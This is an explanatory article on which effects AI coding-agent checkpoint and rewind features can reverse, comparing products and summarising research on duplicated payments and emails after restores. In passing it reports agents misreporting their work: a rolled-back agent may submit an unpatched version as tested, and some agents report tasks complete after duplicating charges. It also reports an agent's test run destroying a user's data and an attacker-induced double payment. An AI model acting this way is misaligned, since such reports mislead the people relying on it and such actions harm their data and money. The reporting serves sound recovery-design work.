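# What users believe AI agent undo and checkpoint features can reverse

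## What it means to undo an agent's actions

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages. Many agent products can return some of what the agent changed to an earlier state, a feature vendors call undo, rewind, restore, checkpoint or version history. These features usually restore files and the conversation but not other effects. For example, a rewind does not recall a delivered email or refund a charge to a card. What users think these features can reverse may affect how much they let an agent do unsupervised, but researchers have seldom measured these beliefs or their effect.

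A language model acts on files by writing requests for tool calls, which are named operations with arguments, such as writing certain lines to a certain file. A harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, carries out these requests. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness parses the model's output for special tags, runs the requested tool and returns the result to the model, which then proposes its next call. Claude Code, the coding agent documented in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, is a harness. The harness is a natural place to build undo because every tool call passes through it before running, so it can first copy whatever the call is about to change. Such a saved copy of selected state is a checkpoint, and a rollback restores that state from the checkpoint.

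Suppose a small company asks an agent to correct a pricing error in its web shop. In one run, the agent edits a configuration file with its edit tool, deletes a folder of old price lists with a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), changes 200 rows in the live database, emails 40 customers about the new prices, and charges one customer's card for an underpayment. The user then notices that the agent misread the price list and presses rewind.

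### Undo in a program that owns its data

Undo works in a word processor because the program controls all the state it changes. The document is in the program's memory, every edit goes through the program's own commands, and nobody else has a copy of the paragraph the writer just deleted. Even then, according to an article in Salon (2000), complete undo requires the program to preserve every piece of information it changes and the programmer to write a matching undo function for each action. The article estimated that this makes a program at least three times as complex as one without undo. It also named "send e-mail" as an action that is inherently impossible to undo.

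Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, tried to extend word-processor undo to a whole email service. Their system rewound everything on the server to a point before an administrator's mistake, let the administrator make repairs, and then replayed the mail deliveries and users' mailbox operations since that point. This was possible because the system logged every user interaction and controlled the underlying storage. However, replay could change mail that users had already seen, a problem the system could manage but not eliminate. For example, if the administrator had installed a better spam filter, replay could delete a message that its recipient had read the day before. Changes to mail that nobody had seen did not cause this problem, and were often the purpose of the repair.

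An agent has less control than that mail system had. It acts through other people's servers, usually with permission to make a change but without the access needed to reverse it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) says that payments, messages and records in external systems are hard to undo because the agent does not own them. Of the 435 works on agents that the survey coded, only 27 expose any rollback mechanism.

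### The recovery boundary

Engineers who design crash recovery for distributed systems faced the same limit long before language models. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that a printer cannot undo a printed character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has dispensed. They conclude that a system must take precautions before it releases output, because it cannot count on the outside world to roll back.

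Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize the idea in *Safe to Resume?*. They model an agent system as a set of processes $\mathcal{P} = \{P_1, \dots, P_n\}$, where a process is any component whose state changes independently. The main agent, the stored conversation and the workspace filesystem can each count as a process. A checkpoint records the state of a subset of these processes, $K \subseteq \mathcal{P}$, which is called its recovery boundary. The outside world, $W$, is outside the agent system and includes remote services, payment systems, mailboxes and databases.

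If the user rolls back at time $t_r$, the agent resumes from a combination of three parts:

$$\left( C_K,\; \rho_{\mathcal{P} \setminus K},\; W^{t_r} \right)$$

Here $C_K$ is the checkpoint, which consists of the saved states of the processes it covers. The term $\rho_{\mathcal{P} \setminus K}$ represents the states that the other processes end up in, which may be their present ones. The last term, $W^{t_r}$, is the state of the world at the time of the rollback, and it does not depend on $K$. A checkpoint of the entire agent system, with $K = \mathcal{P}$, therefore removes the middle term but leaves $W^{t_r}$ unchanged.

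A rewind can therefore miss a change for two different reasons. The deleted folder of price lists was on the user's own disk, so a checkpoint that copied the whole disk would have restored it. A rewind that covers only edited files misses the folder because its designers chose a small $K$. The 40 emails are in $W$, and no choice of $K$ can cover them. Both are external effects, if that term means any change an agent makes outside the recovery boundary. Users may find it odd to call the folder's deletion external, since the folder may have been in the same directory as the edited file.

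### What the agent remembers and what it has changed

A rollback can also treat an agent's memory differently from the effects of its actions. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call these epistemic state and world state. Epistemic state is the agent's context, including the information it has gathered so far. Because this is only data, a harness can always roll it back by cutting the conversation back to an earlier point. World state can be only partly rolled back, and how much depends on the action. Ke (2026), in *Quine*, makes nearly the same division and argues that the two should be separately reversible. After a failed attempt, a user may want to undo the file edits but let the agent keep what it learned about why the attempt failed.

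Under this division, files are part of the world state, along with emails and payments, but they are also what coding agents most often checkpoint. Something can therefore be part of the world state and still fall within the recovery boundary. (Mraz and colleagues instead group an agent's unstaged files with its local state, and reserve "external" for shared repositories, databases and web services.) A user who sees a rewind change files on disk could easily suppose that it changes the rest of the world state too.

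The agent's memory can differ from the actual state of the world even when nobody rolls anything back. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, separates what a tool call returns to the agent from what it does to the remote system. In one example, an agent renews a subscription for 1,200. The payment gateway commits the charge, but the confirmation gets lost on the network, and the agent's context contains only a timeout error. The agent therefore cannot list the charge as something to undo. Rolling back the conversation in the web-shop run creates a similar mismatch, because the restored conversation predates the emails that 40 customers still have.

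### Exact restoration, compensation and irreversible effects

Exact restoration puts state back as it was, with no remaining difference. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for it:

1. A full record of the prior state exists, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
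3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Waghmare and Sufi apply a strict standard for undoing an action. In one of their tests, a tool created a table in SQLite, a small database engine, with a column that numbers its rows automatically. Dropping the table left behind an empty internal table that had not existed before. The leftover table is harmless, but because the database did not return to its original state, they count the result as compensation rather than a true undo.

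Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction email. Zhai and colleagues define an action $a$ as reversible if it has an inverse $a^{-1}$ such that performing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ amounts to doing nothing. An action is compensable if it has no inverse but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost is prohibitive. They prove that once a compensable action conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating, and that once an irreversible action does, the user cannot get everything they want. The proof follows directly from the definitions. The hard part is classifying a real agent's actions correctly, and the result's usefulness depends on doing so.

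The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They seem to have different effects of the same email in mind. A correction can repair a customer's false belief about a price, but the customer has still received the original message. Payments are similarly hard to classify. Zhai and colleagues call a settled transaction irreversible, although a merchant can often refund one. A refund returns the money but leaves both entries on the statement, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that a nominal refund does not by itself show that all the consequences are bounded.

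Whether a deletion can be undone depends on what was saved beforehand. In Zhai and colleagues' scheme, creating a file and deleting it are an inverse pair, while deleting unique data without a backup is irreversible. The shell command could be identical in both cases.

Claude Code's rewind can stand in for file-level rewinds in the web-shop run. Anthropic states that the rewind restores edits made with the agent's file-editing tools but does not track files changed by shell commands. *How Claude Code works* adds that checkpoints cannot cover actions on remote systems, and lists databases, APIs (the interfaces through which programs call outside services) and deployments. Emails and card charges go through such services. The folder row in the table covers the case where the agent had not previously edited any of the price lists. This matters because, according to Anthropic's developer documentation,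 a rewind can undo a shell command's changes to a file if an edit tool had already modified that file in the main conversation.

| Action in the run | Where the change lands | Does a file-level rewind reverse it? | Best recovery by any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file with the edit tool | Workspace, inside the recovery boundary | Yes | Exact restoration |
| Deletes a folder with a shell command | User's disk, outside the boundary | No | Exact restoration if another copy exists; otherwise none |
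| Changes 200 rows in a live database | Outside world | No | Old values, if someone saved them; exact only if no outsider saw or used the new ones |
| Emails 40 customers | Outside world | No | Compensation, by a correction |
| Charges a card | Outside world | No | Compensation, by a refund |

The file edit passes all three of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, as long as nobody outside has used the file since. The deleted folder fails the first because there is no copy of it. The emails fail the third as soon as they arrive. The charge also fails the third, and it fails the second because the company has no authority to change a bank's ledger.

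The database rows are harder to classify. The agent evidently has permission to write to them, but it can restore the old prices only if it or the database kept them. The shop was also live, so a customer could have bought something at the wrong price before the user noticed. Restoring the 200 rows would correct the price list but would not change that sale.

### Two ways to be wrong about undo

What a user expects rewind to do in each of these cases depends on their mental model of it. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report by Carroll and Olson for the US National Research Council, defines a mental model as what a user understands about a system: its parts, how it works and why it works that way. The key feature is that the user can "run" the model, trying out an action mentally and predicting the result before deciding whether to perform it. The report contrasts this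 with the more elementary approach of memorizing a sequence of actions for a common task. Novices in particular often work from such sequences, with no knowledge of the underlying system.

A Claude Code user may know that pressing Esc twice at an empty prompt opens the rewind menu, but have no view about whether rewind can restore a deleted folder. Asked about this in a survey, the user would have to work out an answer on the spot, perhaps by analogy with a word processor. The survey may therefore record a guess that the question itself prompted, which is a reason for some caution about what such surveys measure.

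A user who does hold a view can err in either direction. They overestimate reversibility when they believe a feature can reverse an effect that it cannot, such as when they expect rewind to recover the price lists. A user who underestimates it might repair a bad edit by hand because they assume that closing a session discards its checkpoints. Claude Code saves checkpoints with the conversation and still offers them after the user resumes it. Underestimating wastes effort, or leads a user to withhold work that the agent could safely have done. Overestimating is likely to do more harm, because the user tends to discover the mistake only when they need the feature and the folder is already gone.

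One person can make both mistakes at once, about different rows of the table, so a single score for how reversible someone thinks agents' actions are would hide much of this difference. The belief also has to be about a particular feature, because a user who says that the folder is recoverable may be thinking of last night's backup, and may be right. A report that an agent destroyed someone's files also does not establish that the owner overestimated undo. The owner may have known that rewind would not help and accepted the risk, or may never have thought about undo.

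## What coding-agent checkpoints save and what they leave out

In the web-shop run, a file-level rewind restored the configuration file but not the deleted price lists, although both were on the user's disk. The difference depends on which files the harness copies and when. Anthropic documents Claude Code's checkpoints in enough detail to trace one from start to finish.

### One checkpoint in Claude Code

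When a user types a prompt such as "update the shipping rates", Claude Code creates a checkpoint for it. It saves the old version of each file before one of three tools modifies it, instead of copying the whole project. Anthropic lists the tools as Write, which creates or overwrites a file; Edit, which changes part of one; and NotebookEdit, which changes cells in a Jupyter notebook. If the agent edits `shipping.json` and creates `rates.js`, rewinding to the prompt restores the old contents of `shipping.json` and deletes `rates.js`.

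Users can rewind only to the points where they sent a prompt. If the agent makes forty edits in response to one prompt and the thirtieth is a mistake, the user can undo all forty or ask the agent to fix the mistake, but cannot rewind to just after the twenty-ninth.

Anthropic states that Claude Code keeps the copies only for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes all of a session's copies about 30 days after it last saved one. Rewinding to a checkpoint whose copies have been deleted can fail with the message "No files were restored".

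To go back, the user opens the rewind menu, picks one of their earlier prompts and chooses what to do with it:

| Menu option | Files on disk | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Restore code and conversation | Tracked files return to that point | Returns to that point |
| Restore code | Tracked files return to that point | Stays as it is |
| Restore conversation | Stay as they are | Returns to that point |
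| Summarize from here | Stay as they are | A summary replaces the later messages |
| Summarize up to here | Stay as they are | A summary replaces the earlier messages |

Having separate options for code and conversation comes close to what Ke recommends. "Restore conversation" removes the record of the edits from the agent's context but leaves the edits on disk. Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's software kit have to turn checkpointing on, and its rewind function works only like "Restore code", restoring files but not the conversation.

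### Changes that Claude Code does not copy

The main documented gap is changes made by shell commands, such as Anthropic's examples `rm`, `mv` and `cp`. `rm` deletes a file, and its contents are lost unless another copy exists. `mv` moves or renames a file, so the contents survive and the user can move them back by hand. `cp` copies a file, which does no harm unless it overwrites an existing file with the new name. Claude Code has no copy of the overwritten contents.

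The exception is a file that an edit tool had already modified. A rewind can restore that file even after a shell command changes it, presumably because the rewind writes back the whole saved file. The order of events would then matter. If the agent runs `sed -i`, which edits a file in place, and then uses Edit on the same file, the copy that Claude Code saves before the Edit already contains the shell command's change.

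Whether a checkpoint records a change made with an edit tool also depends on which agent made it. Claude Code can start subagents, which each take on part of a task. They have the same edit tools, but Claude Code usually does not record their edits in the session's checkpoints, and Anthropic tells users to revert those edits with Git, a version-control program. The exception is when a skill (a packaged set of instructions) runs as a fork of the session in the foreground, in which case a rewind does undo its edits. Such forks run in the background by default, and a rewind does not undo the edits they make there.

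Checkpoints also don't normally capture the user's manual edits or edits from a concurrent Claude Code session. They capture these edits only in files that the current session has also edited, and a rewind can then erase them.

When restoring code, Claude Code skips symbolic links and hard links, which are directory entries that lead to a file also reachable by another path. A programmer may have many of these without having made any, since the package manager pnpm hard-links files into projects. In this case, Claude Code warns that it restored the code but skipped a certain number of files. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, an earlier version of the developer documentation, lists two more limits: a rewind does not undo the creation, moving or deletion of directories, and checkpointing does not track files on remote or network drives.

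### How five other products compare

A checkpoint can bring back a deleted file only if something triggered a copy before the deletion, the copy included that file, and the restore writes it back. Products differ on all three. Amazon's coding tool Kiro copies individual files much as Claude Code does, according to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, updated on 17 November 2026. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes a broader system for Hermes Agent, which can make a copy before a destructive shell command. Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* covers Google's terminal agent, and VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* covers agents in Microsoft's code editor. The documentation for Cursor, another code editor, covers checkpoints in four short paragraphs.

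| Product | What triggers a copy | What a restore brings back | How long copies last | Covers shell commands? | Covers subagents? | Covers external effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro (desktop editor) | An edit with a built-in tool; each prompt marks a restore point | Files the agent edited, plus the conversation | Not stated | No | Not stated | Not stated, but not file changes by outside tools |
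| Hermes Agent | A file edit or a listed destructive command, at most once per directory per turn; off by default | Files Hermes last wrote, or all captured files with `--all`; also undoes the last chat turn | 20 per project, 7 days after last use, 500 MB in all | Yes, if on the list, which includes `rm`, `mv` and `cp` | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cursor | "Significant changes" by the agent | Modified files only | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
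| Gemini CLI | The user's approval of a tool that modifies files; off by default | All project files, plus the conversation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| VS Code | Each request | Affected workspace files, plus the conversation | Not stated | No | Not stated | No |

Of these five, only VS Code explicitly states that restoring a checkpoint does not reverse network requests, deployments or changes to outside services. It directs users to the recovery controls of the service concerned. For the others, readers have to infer this because the feature restores files. They can safely infer that it won't recall a delivered email, but they can't tell whether it reverses changes made by shell commands and subagents, which change the same files as the agent's own edit tools.

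Replies on Cursor's forum give some details that its documentation omits. One in *Checkpoint storage question*, an older thread, says that checkpoints survive a restart of the editor but disappear when the user deletes the chat. Another in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* says that agents running in Cursor's cloud have no restore button. This is deliberate, because those agents make their changes on a remote machine, not in the user's local workspace.

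### Copying touched files or the whole project

Kiro's desktop editor and Claude Code save only the files that the agent edits. *Never lose your way*, the post that introduced Kiro's checkpoints, says that Kiro does not save the entire codebase. This takes little storage, since a small edit in a huge project requires only one small copy. But the harness has to identify the file before it changes. An edit tool's request includes the file's name in a fixed field, whereas a shell command is free text that can change any number of files, including ones not named in the command.

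Gemini CLI instead records the whole project in a shadow Git repository, a second store of file versions that it keeps in the user's home directory, apart from the project's own Git history. The snapshot includes every project file, so it doesn't matter which program later changes a file. If the agent edits `shipping.json` with the user's approval and then deletes `old-rates.csv` from the shell, restoring the checkpoint from before the edit should bring back both. If the agent only runs the shell command, whether Gemini CLI saves a checkpoint first depends on whether it counts the shell as a tool that modifies files. Its documentation gives `write_file` and `replace` as examples of such tools and does not mention the shell.

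Other products close this gap by taking snapshots more often. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, the coding agent Cline saves the project files every time it modifies a file or runs a command. The terminal version of GitHub Copilot takes a snapshot when the user enters a prompt, before it does anything else. GitHub warns that a rewind reverts everything since that point, including the effects of shell commands and the user's own edits, and that the rewind itself cannot be undone. Copilot can therefore restore much more of the disk than Claude Code can, but a user who wants one file back may lose hours of their own work.

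Whole-project snapshots also use disk space and take time, so designers leave some things out. Nous Research says Hermes keeps checkpoints off by default because they take up storage and most users never use the rollback command. When they are on, Hermes skips any file over 10 MB and any directory with more than 50,000 files, not counting folders it excludes anyway. It takes no checkpoints when the agent's terminal runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own file system. Docker's agent also keeps a shadow repository, which Docker says leaves out newly added files over 2 MiB and everything that the project's Git settings ignore. Programmers tell Git to ignore passwords, local databases and user data, so the files left out tend to have no copy in Git either.

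Checkpointing can also be off without the user noticing. Hermes disables checkpoints if it cannot find Git. Tabnine, whose coding agent stores the same things as Gemini CLI, warns that without Git its checkpointing "will silently fail".

Users' knowledge of one product may not apply to another, or even to another version of the same product. In Kiro's terminal version, checkpoints use a shadow Git repository and are an experimental feature that the user must turn on, according to Kiro's *Checkpointing*. Kiro's web and mobile versions have no checkpoints. In Kiro's terminal, the command `/rewind` starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves files unchanged, while in Copilot's terminal the same command resets the entire workspace.

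### Cursor's subagents

In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a Cursor user reported a bug in version 2.7.0-pre.162, a nightly build dated 29 March 2026. Rolling back to a checkpoint reversed the main agent's edits but left the subagents' edits in place. Cursor's team called this a known issue and recommended `git reset`, which the user was already using. That workaround can only restore files to a state the user has saved in Git.

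The problem was at least two months old by then. Artemonim's *There is no "redo" button when working with subagents* reported that the button for undoing a request did not appear in version 2.4.0-pre.29, a build from 13 January 2026, if subagents had made all the changes. That may be the less harmful failure, because the user can at least see that undo is unavailable. In the March version, the rollback appeared to work but left some of the agent's changes in the project.

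Cursor has not announced a fix in either thread, and both have closed automatically. None of the checkpoint threads listed on Cursor's forum up to mid-September 2026 has a title announcing one, and the current documentation does not specify whether a restore covers subagents. Users were posting about version 3.17 by late August, many releases later, so Cursor may have fixed the problem without saying so, but it is safer for now to assume it has not. In August, Cursor's staff explained in *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask* that each chat keeps its own snapshots of individual files. Cursor's *Agent mode* describes subagents as running in separate context windows, so their edits may never enter the main chat's record, though Cursor has not confirmed this.

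Under "expected behavior," Artemonim wrote that the chat should take account of both the agent's actions and its subagents' actions. This is a small piece of evidence about what users believe, because it is one experienced user's view of what undo should cover, written after discovering that it did not. It does not show what Artemonim assumed beforehand or how many other users assume the same. Anthropic documents nearly the same behavior in Claude Code as a limitation, while Cursor's team treats it as a defect, so the two companies do not seem to agree on what users are entitled to expect.

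### One deletion, several outcomes

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to get rid of last year's prices, which are in `prices-2025.csv`. If the agent used Write to empty the file, Claude Code would copy it first, and a rewind would restore every row. But the agent is more likely to run `rm prices-2025.csv`, since none of the three tracked tools deletes files. Claude Code would then have no copy, and a rewind would not bring the file back.

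Suppose the agent had used Edit to correct a typo in that file earlier in the same session. Under the exception in Anthropic's developer documentation, the `rm` would then be reversible, and rewinding to a prompt after the correction should restore the file. If the main agent had handed the job to a background subagent, the user would probably lose the rows even if the subagent used Write.

The user typed the same request each time, but the model chose the tool, and its closing message might well be the same too. A user who approves every command will see the `rm` command, but to tell whether rewinding can restore the file, they would have to know which tools Claude Code tracks and remember whether it had edited this file before. The rewind menu gives a partial clue. The option to restore code appears only if there are tracked changes to revert, so it is missing if the agent only deleted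 the file. If the agent also edited `shipping.json` in that turn, the option appears and restores `shipping.json`, but the price list stays missing. The warning about skipped files does not help, because it counts files that Claude Code tracked and then skipped.

VS Code has a similar gap earlier, when a user reviews the Copilot agent's changes. Its list of pending edits shows only changes made with supported edit tools. It omits files the agent deleted with terminal commands, so the user may not know there is anything to recover.

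In Hermes, with checkpoints on, whether the user gets the price list back depends on the restore command. Hermes takes a snapshot before `rm`, so the price list is saved. However, to protect the user's own edits, a plain `/rollback` skips any file whose current contents differ from what Hermes last wrote, including files Hermes never wrote. By that rule, a price list that the user created would stay deleted until they ran the command again with `--all`. Hermes lists the files it skips. If Hermes has not yet written any files in the project, a plain `/rollback` restores everything.

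Even a harness that checks commands for `rm` can miss a deletion inside a program that the agent runs. A Cursor user described such a case in *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint* (2026). On 13 July 2026 the agent wrote a test for the user's application and ran it. The project's test code empties its data folder before each run, and the agent had pointed it at the real folder instead of a temporary one. The test erased chat logs, private keys and characters the user had created. The only command shown was the one to run tests, and Git had no copy because the user had set it to ignore the folder. Undelete tools and Windows snapshots didn't help either. One character survived because the user kept backups of it elsewhere.

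The user had switched off Cursor's automatic review of commands after too many false alarms, and doubted that it would have caught this command. In their post, they asked Cursor to let checkpoints cover ignored folders, but did not say whether they had thought before that day that checkpoints already did.

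## What goes wrong when a checkpoint is restored

The user whose test run emptied a data folder lost files because no checkpoint held copies of them. Even when a checkpoint has the copies and the harness writes them back correctly, a restore can erase work that someone did after the checkpoint. It can also remove the agent's only record of an email it has sent, so that the agent sends it again.

### Edits made after the checkpoint

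Suppose an agent enters a wrong rate in `shipping.json`, and before anyone notices, the shop's owner corrects a phone number in the same file. The checkpoint holds the whole file as it was before the agent's edit, with the right rate and the wrong phone number. Restoring it fixes the rate but also undoes the owner's correction.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a file that may have changed since an agent edited it. An unconditional snapshot writes back the whole saved file. A guarded restore does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. Otherwise, it leaves the file unchanged and lets a person decide. A three-way merge compares the saved, agent-edited and current versions so that it can remove the agent's change and keep the later one. If the two changes overlap, it leaves the file unchanged.

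They tried each method on four test files, which differed in their character set and line endings, in four situations. This made 48 observations, and the four files gave the same result every time:

| Situation | Unconditional snapshot | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file after the agent | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
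| Someone later edits a different paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the later one |
| Someone later edits the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| The harness cannot save a copy first | Blocks the agent's edit | Blocks the agent's edit | Blocks the agent's edit |

Because the files were so similar, the 48 observations show how three algorithms behave but cannot be used to estimate how often users lose work. The unconditional snapshot's failures follow directly from its design. The results for the other two algorithms are more informative because they show the drawbacks of avoiding those failures. When someone had edited the file later, the guarded restore never lost their work, but it never removed the agent's mistake either. The merge kept the later work and removed the mistake in four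 of eight cases. Waghmare and Sufi finished each later edit before starting the restore, so they did not test what happens when someone is still typing.

A developer could easily miss the problem because the unconditional snapshot passes the obvious test for undo, which is whether the file ends up identical to the earlier version. In a related test, Waghmare and Sufi used an agent's tool to create a database table, added a row as a later user might, and then undid the creation by dropping the table. The database matched its original state exactly, but the later row was gone.

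Kiro warns users that reverting to a checkpoint discards any changes they made to a file, by hand or with a formatting tool, after Kiro copied it. Hermes's plain `/rollback` is closer to the guarded method.

Here the user expects the rewind to reverse only the agent's work, but it also reverses some of their own. This is a different misunderstanding from expecting a rewind to recall an email. Kiro's warning suggests that some users do not expect to lose their own work, but the experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show how many.

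### Actions the agent repeats

In the web-shop run, the agent had already emailed 40 customers and charged a card when the user pressed rewind. If the user restores both the code and the conversation in Claude Code to the prompt that started the task, Claude Code puts that prompt back in the input field to be edited or resent, according to Anthropic's documentation. The restored conversation contains no record of the emails or the charge, so if the user resends the prompt, the agent may well email all 40 customers and charge the card again.

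Wu and colleagues call this an unrecorded external effect. They produced one in LangGraph, a framework in which developers build an agent as a graph of steps and which saves a checkpoint after each step finishes:

1. The user approves an invoice. LangGraph saves a checkpoint in which the payment is approved but not yet made.
2. The next step submits the payment, and the payment service commits it. The same step then asks another service for a receipt. An attacker controls that service and returns an error.
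3. Because the step has failed, LangGraph saves no new checkpoint. The money has moved, but in the latest checkpoint the payment is still pending.
4. LangGraph resumes from that checkpoint, runs the step again and makes a second payment on the strength of one approval.

An ordinary crash between the payment and the next checkpoint would have the same effect. Recording the payment before making it does not solve the problem, because a crash can then leave a record of a payment that never happened. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with an external action and caused a failure in each between the action and its checkpoint. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came before the checkpoint and in 93 when it came after.

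Those figures are high because the failures came at the worst possible moment. The same paper's broader test restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each of 1,735 agent runs, and only 40 runs had an unrecorded external effect. Most of the tasks involved local files and databases, so there were few outside actions to repeat, but an agent that handles invoices and email would have more.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared trials with and without a checkpoint restore. An agent transferred money through a simulated bank, using Claude Code's checkpoints with the model Qwen3-32B. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 trials without one did. The paper also collects complaints about the side effects of tool calls in 12 agent frameworks, including one about a CrewAI agent team that ran twice and sent its emails again. Several of the complaints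 involve retries or double triggers with no restore, so agents also repeat actions for other reasons.

Frameworks differ on whether finished work runs again after a restore, and their documentation is not always reliable. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks. CrewAI's documentation states that a restored run continues without "re-running completed work", but version 1.15.2 ran completed steps again, including their outside effects. Developers using LlamaIndex Workflows are told to make earlier work safe to repeat. LangGraph did not repeat finished work after pausing for a person's answer, but it did after the operating system killed the process. Someone using a finished product usually cannot tell which framework it uses, let alone how that framework handles a restore.

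The opposite mismatch can also occur, when the files are restored but the conversation is not. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that patches a security flaw, runs the tests and notes that they passed. If a rollback removes the patch but keeps the note, the agent may submit the flawed version as tested. In their broader test, 489 of the 694 runs with Hermes and Cline ended with this general kind of inconsistency. Claude Code's "Restore code" option would leave a similar mismatch.

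### Keys and logs that prevent repeats

An idempotency key is a unique label that a client attaches to a request. The first time a service receives the key, it performs the action and stores the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without repeating the action. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves that with such a service, a client can keep resending a request under the same key until it gets an answer, and the action will happen exactly once. This holds even if the first request is still on its way. In Li's simulated services, accepting a key on every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

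Li's agents faced lost or delayed responses but still had their earlier messages, so they could look up the key and reuse it. A restore can remove the key along with everything else. In the *ACRFence* experiment, the bank checked for duplicates by reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number, so the bank treated the transfer as new. For a key to survive, the harness has to create it and save it in the checkpoint before the action, or store it somewhere a rollback does not touch.

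Letting the model choose the key seems unreliable even without a restore. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. They estimate that the agent did harm by continuing in about 25% of such cases (95% interval 16% to 34%). Two thirds of the harmful cases involved duplicated operations. In a small pilot, they had a model label each operation. Harm still occurred in 5 of 17 episodes, compared with 6 of 17 without labels, because the model gave the repeated operation a new label.

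A harness could instead compute the key from the request's content, so that identical requests share a key. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. It would also have matched legitimate repeats in 30 episodes, such as adding a product back to a cart that the agent had emptied. It would not have caught a first-time mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Emails are hard to match this way because a model asked to write the same message twice will probably word it differently.

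Keys also work only where the service supports them. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, only 3 of 12 workflows used a service that tracked keys, and attaching keys to every request reduced the share of trials with duplicates only from 53% to 45%. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) cites a draft internet standard under which each server sets a limited period for keeping keys. Automatic recovery from a crash may fall within that period, but a user can rewind to a checkpoint that is days old, when the server may no longer have the key.

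The other remedy is a log of committed effects, which the harness keeps outside the recovery boundary and checks before each external action. In the *ACRFence* proposal, a second language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the request matches one the agent has already made, the harness returns the recorded result without repeating the action. If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, the harness blocks it until someone explicitly chooses to start a new branch. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request.

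Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built and tested a runtime that combines a log with keys. Across 200 crashes and replays, it repeated no actions, while each of three simpler runtimes repeated 117. Without the log, the runtime still repeated no actions, presumably because the service still honored the keys, but it had no completed record of 170 actions that had taken place. When the runtime kept the log but never checked with the service what had happened, all 100 crashes that followed an action were left unresolved. A customer would not be charged twice in that case, but there would be no way to know whether the charge had gone through. The full runtime had about one-seventh the throughput of the simplest one.

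*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) likewise found that keys and saved records prevent different kinds of duplicates. An agent that lost its record after a restart could repeat its action at a different supplier, where keys could not prevent the duplicate. An agent that kept its record went back to the original supplier, but acted twice there if the supplier ignored keys. All 60 restarts eventually returned success, but 25 contained a duplicate. Li's agents also reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes in which they duplicated an action, so a customer's complaint may be the first sign of a second charge.

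Some conflicts after a restore come from a new action rather than a repeated one. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is buying one laptop for a school. The agent obtains approval, authorizes payment to one supplier, and then restores an earlier checkpoint to compare another supplier. An idempotency key would not stop it from paying the second supplier too, because that is a new payment to a different company. To prevent this, the harness would need a rule that the school is buying only one laptop and a record of the first payment that the agent cannot alter.

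A log can also supply the agent's own history. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and workspace files together. The system reads everything before the checkpoint from its log instead of running it again, so those actions do not recur. It also gives the restored agent a summary of the abandoned attempt, meant for lessons such as which ideas failed. That summary could in principle mention the emails too.

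### What public reports show about recovery

Controlled tests like these reveal little about how recovery goes in everyday use. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for evidence of everyday recovery in public reports, up to 9 November 2026, on 50 systems: 26 coding-agent harnesses, 12 runtimes for long-lived agents and 12 research prototypes. For each system, the study graded the best evidence it found on eight recovery mechanisms. The grades ran from no evidence, through documentation, demonstrations and measured tests, up to a report by an identifiable person who had used the mechanism in a real run.

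The search found 128 real-use reports, all about the harnesses and runtimes. Only 19 describe a full recovery, while 54 describe a partial recovery, 45 describe a failure, and 10 are unclear.

| Mechanism | What it does | Real-use reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and resume | Continues a stopped run from saved state | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | Returns the agent's own state to an earlier point | 15 | 1 |
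| Human approval or interruption | Lets a person refuse or stop an action | 22 | 7 |
| Trace logs | Keep a record that a person can use for repairs | 25 | 7 |
| Retries (20 reports), validation checks (7) and sandboxes (12) | Repeat failed calls, test results or confine the agent | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation | Offsets effects already committed in outside systems | 0 | 0 |

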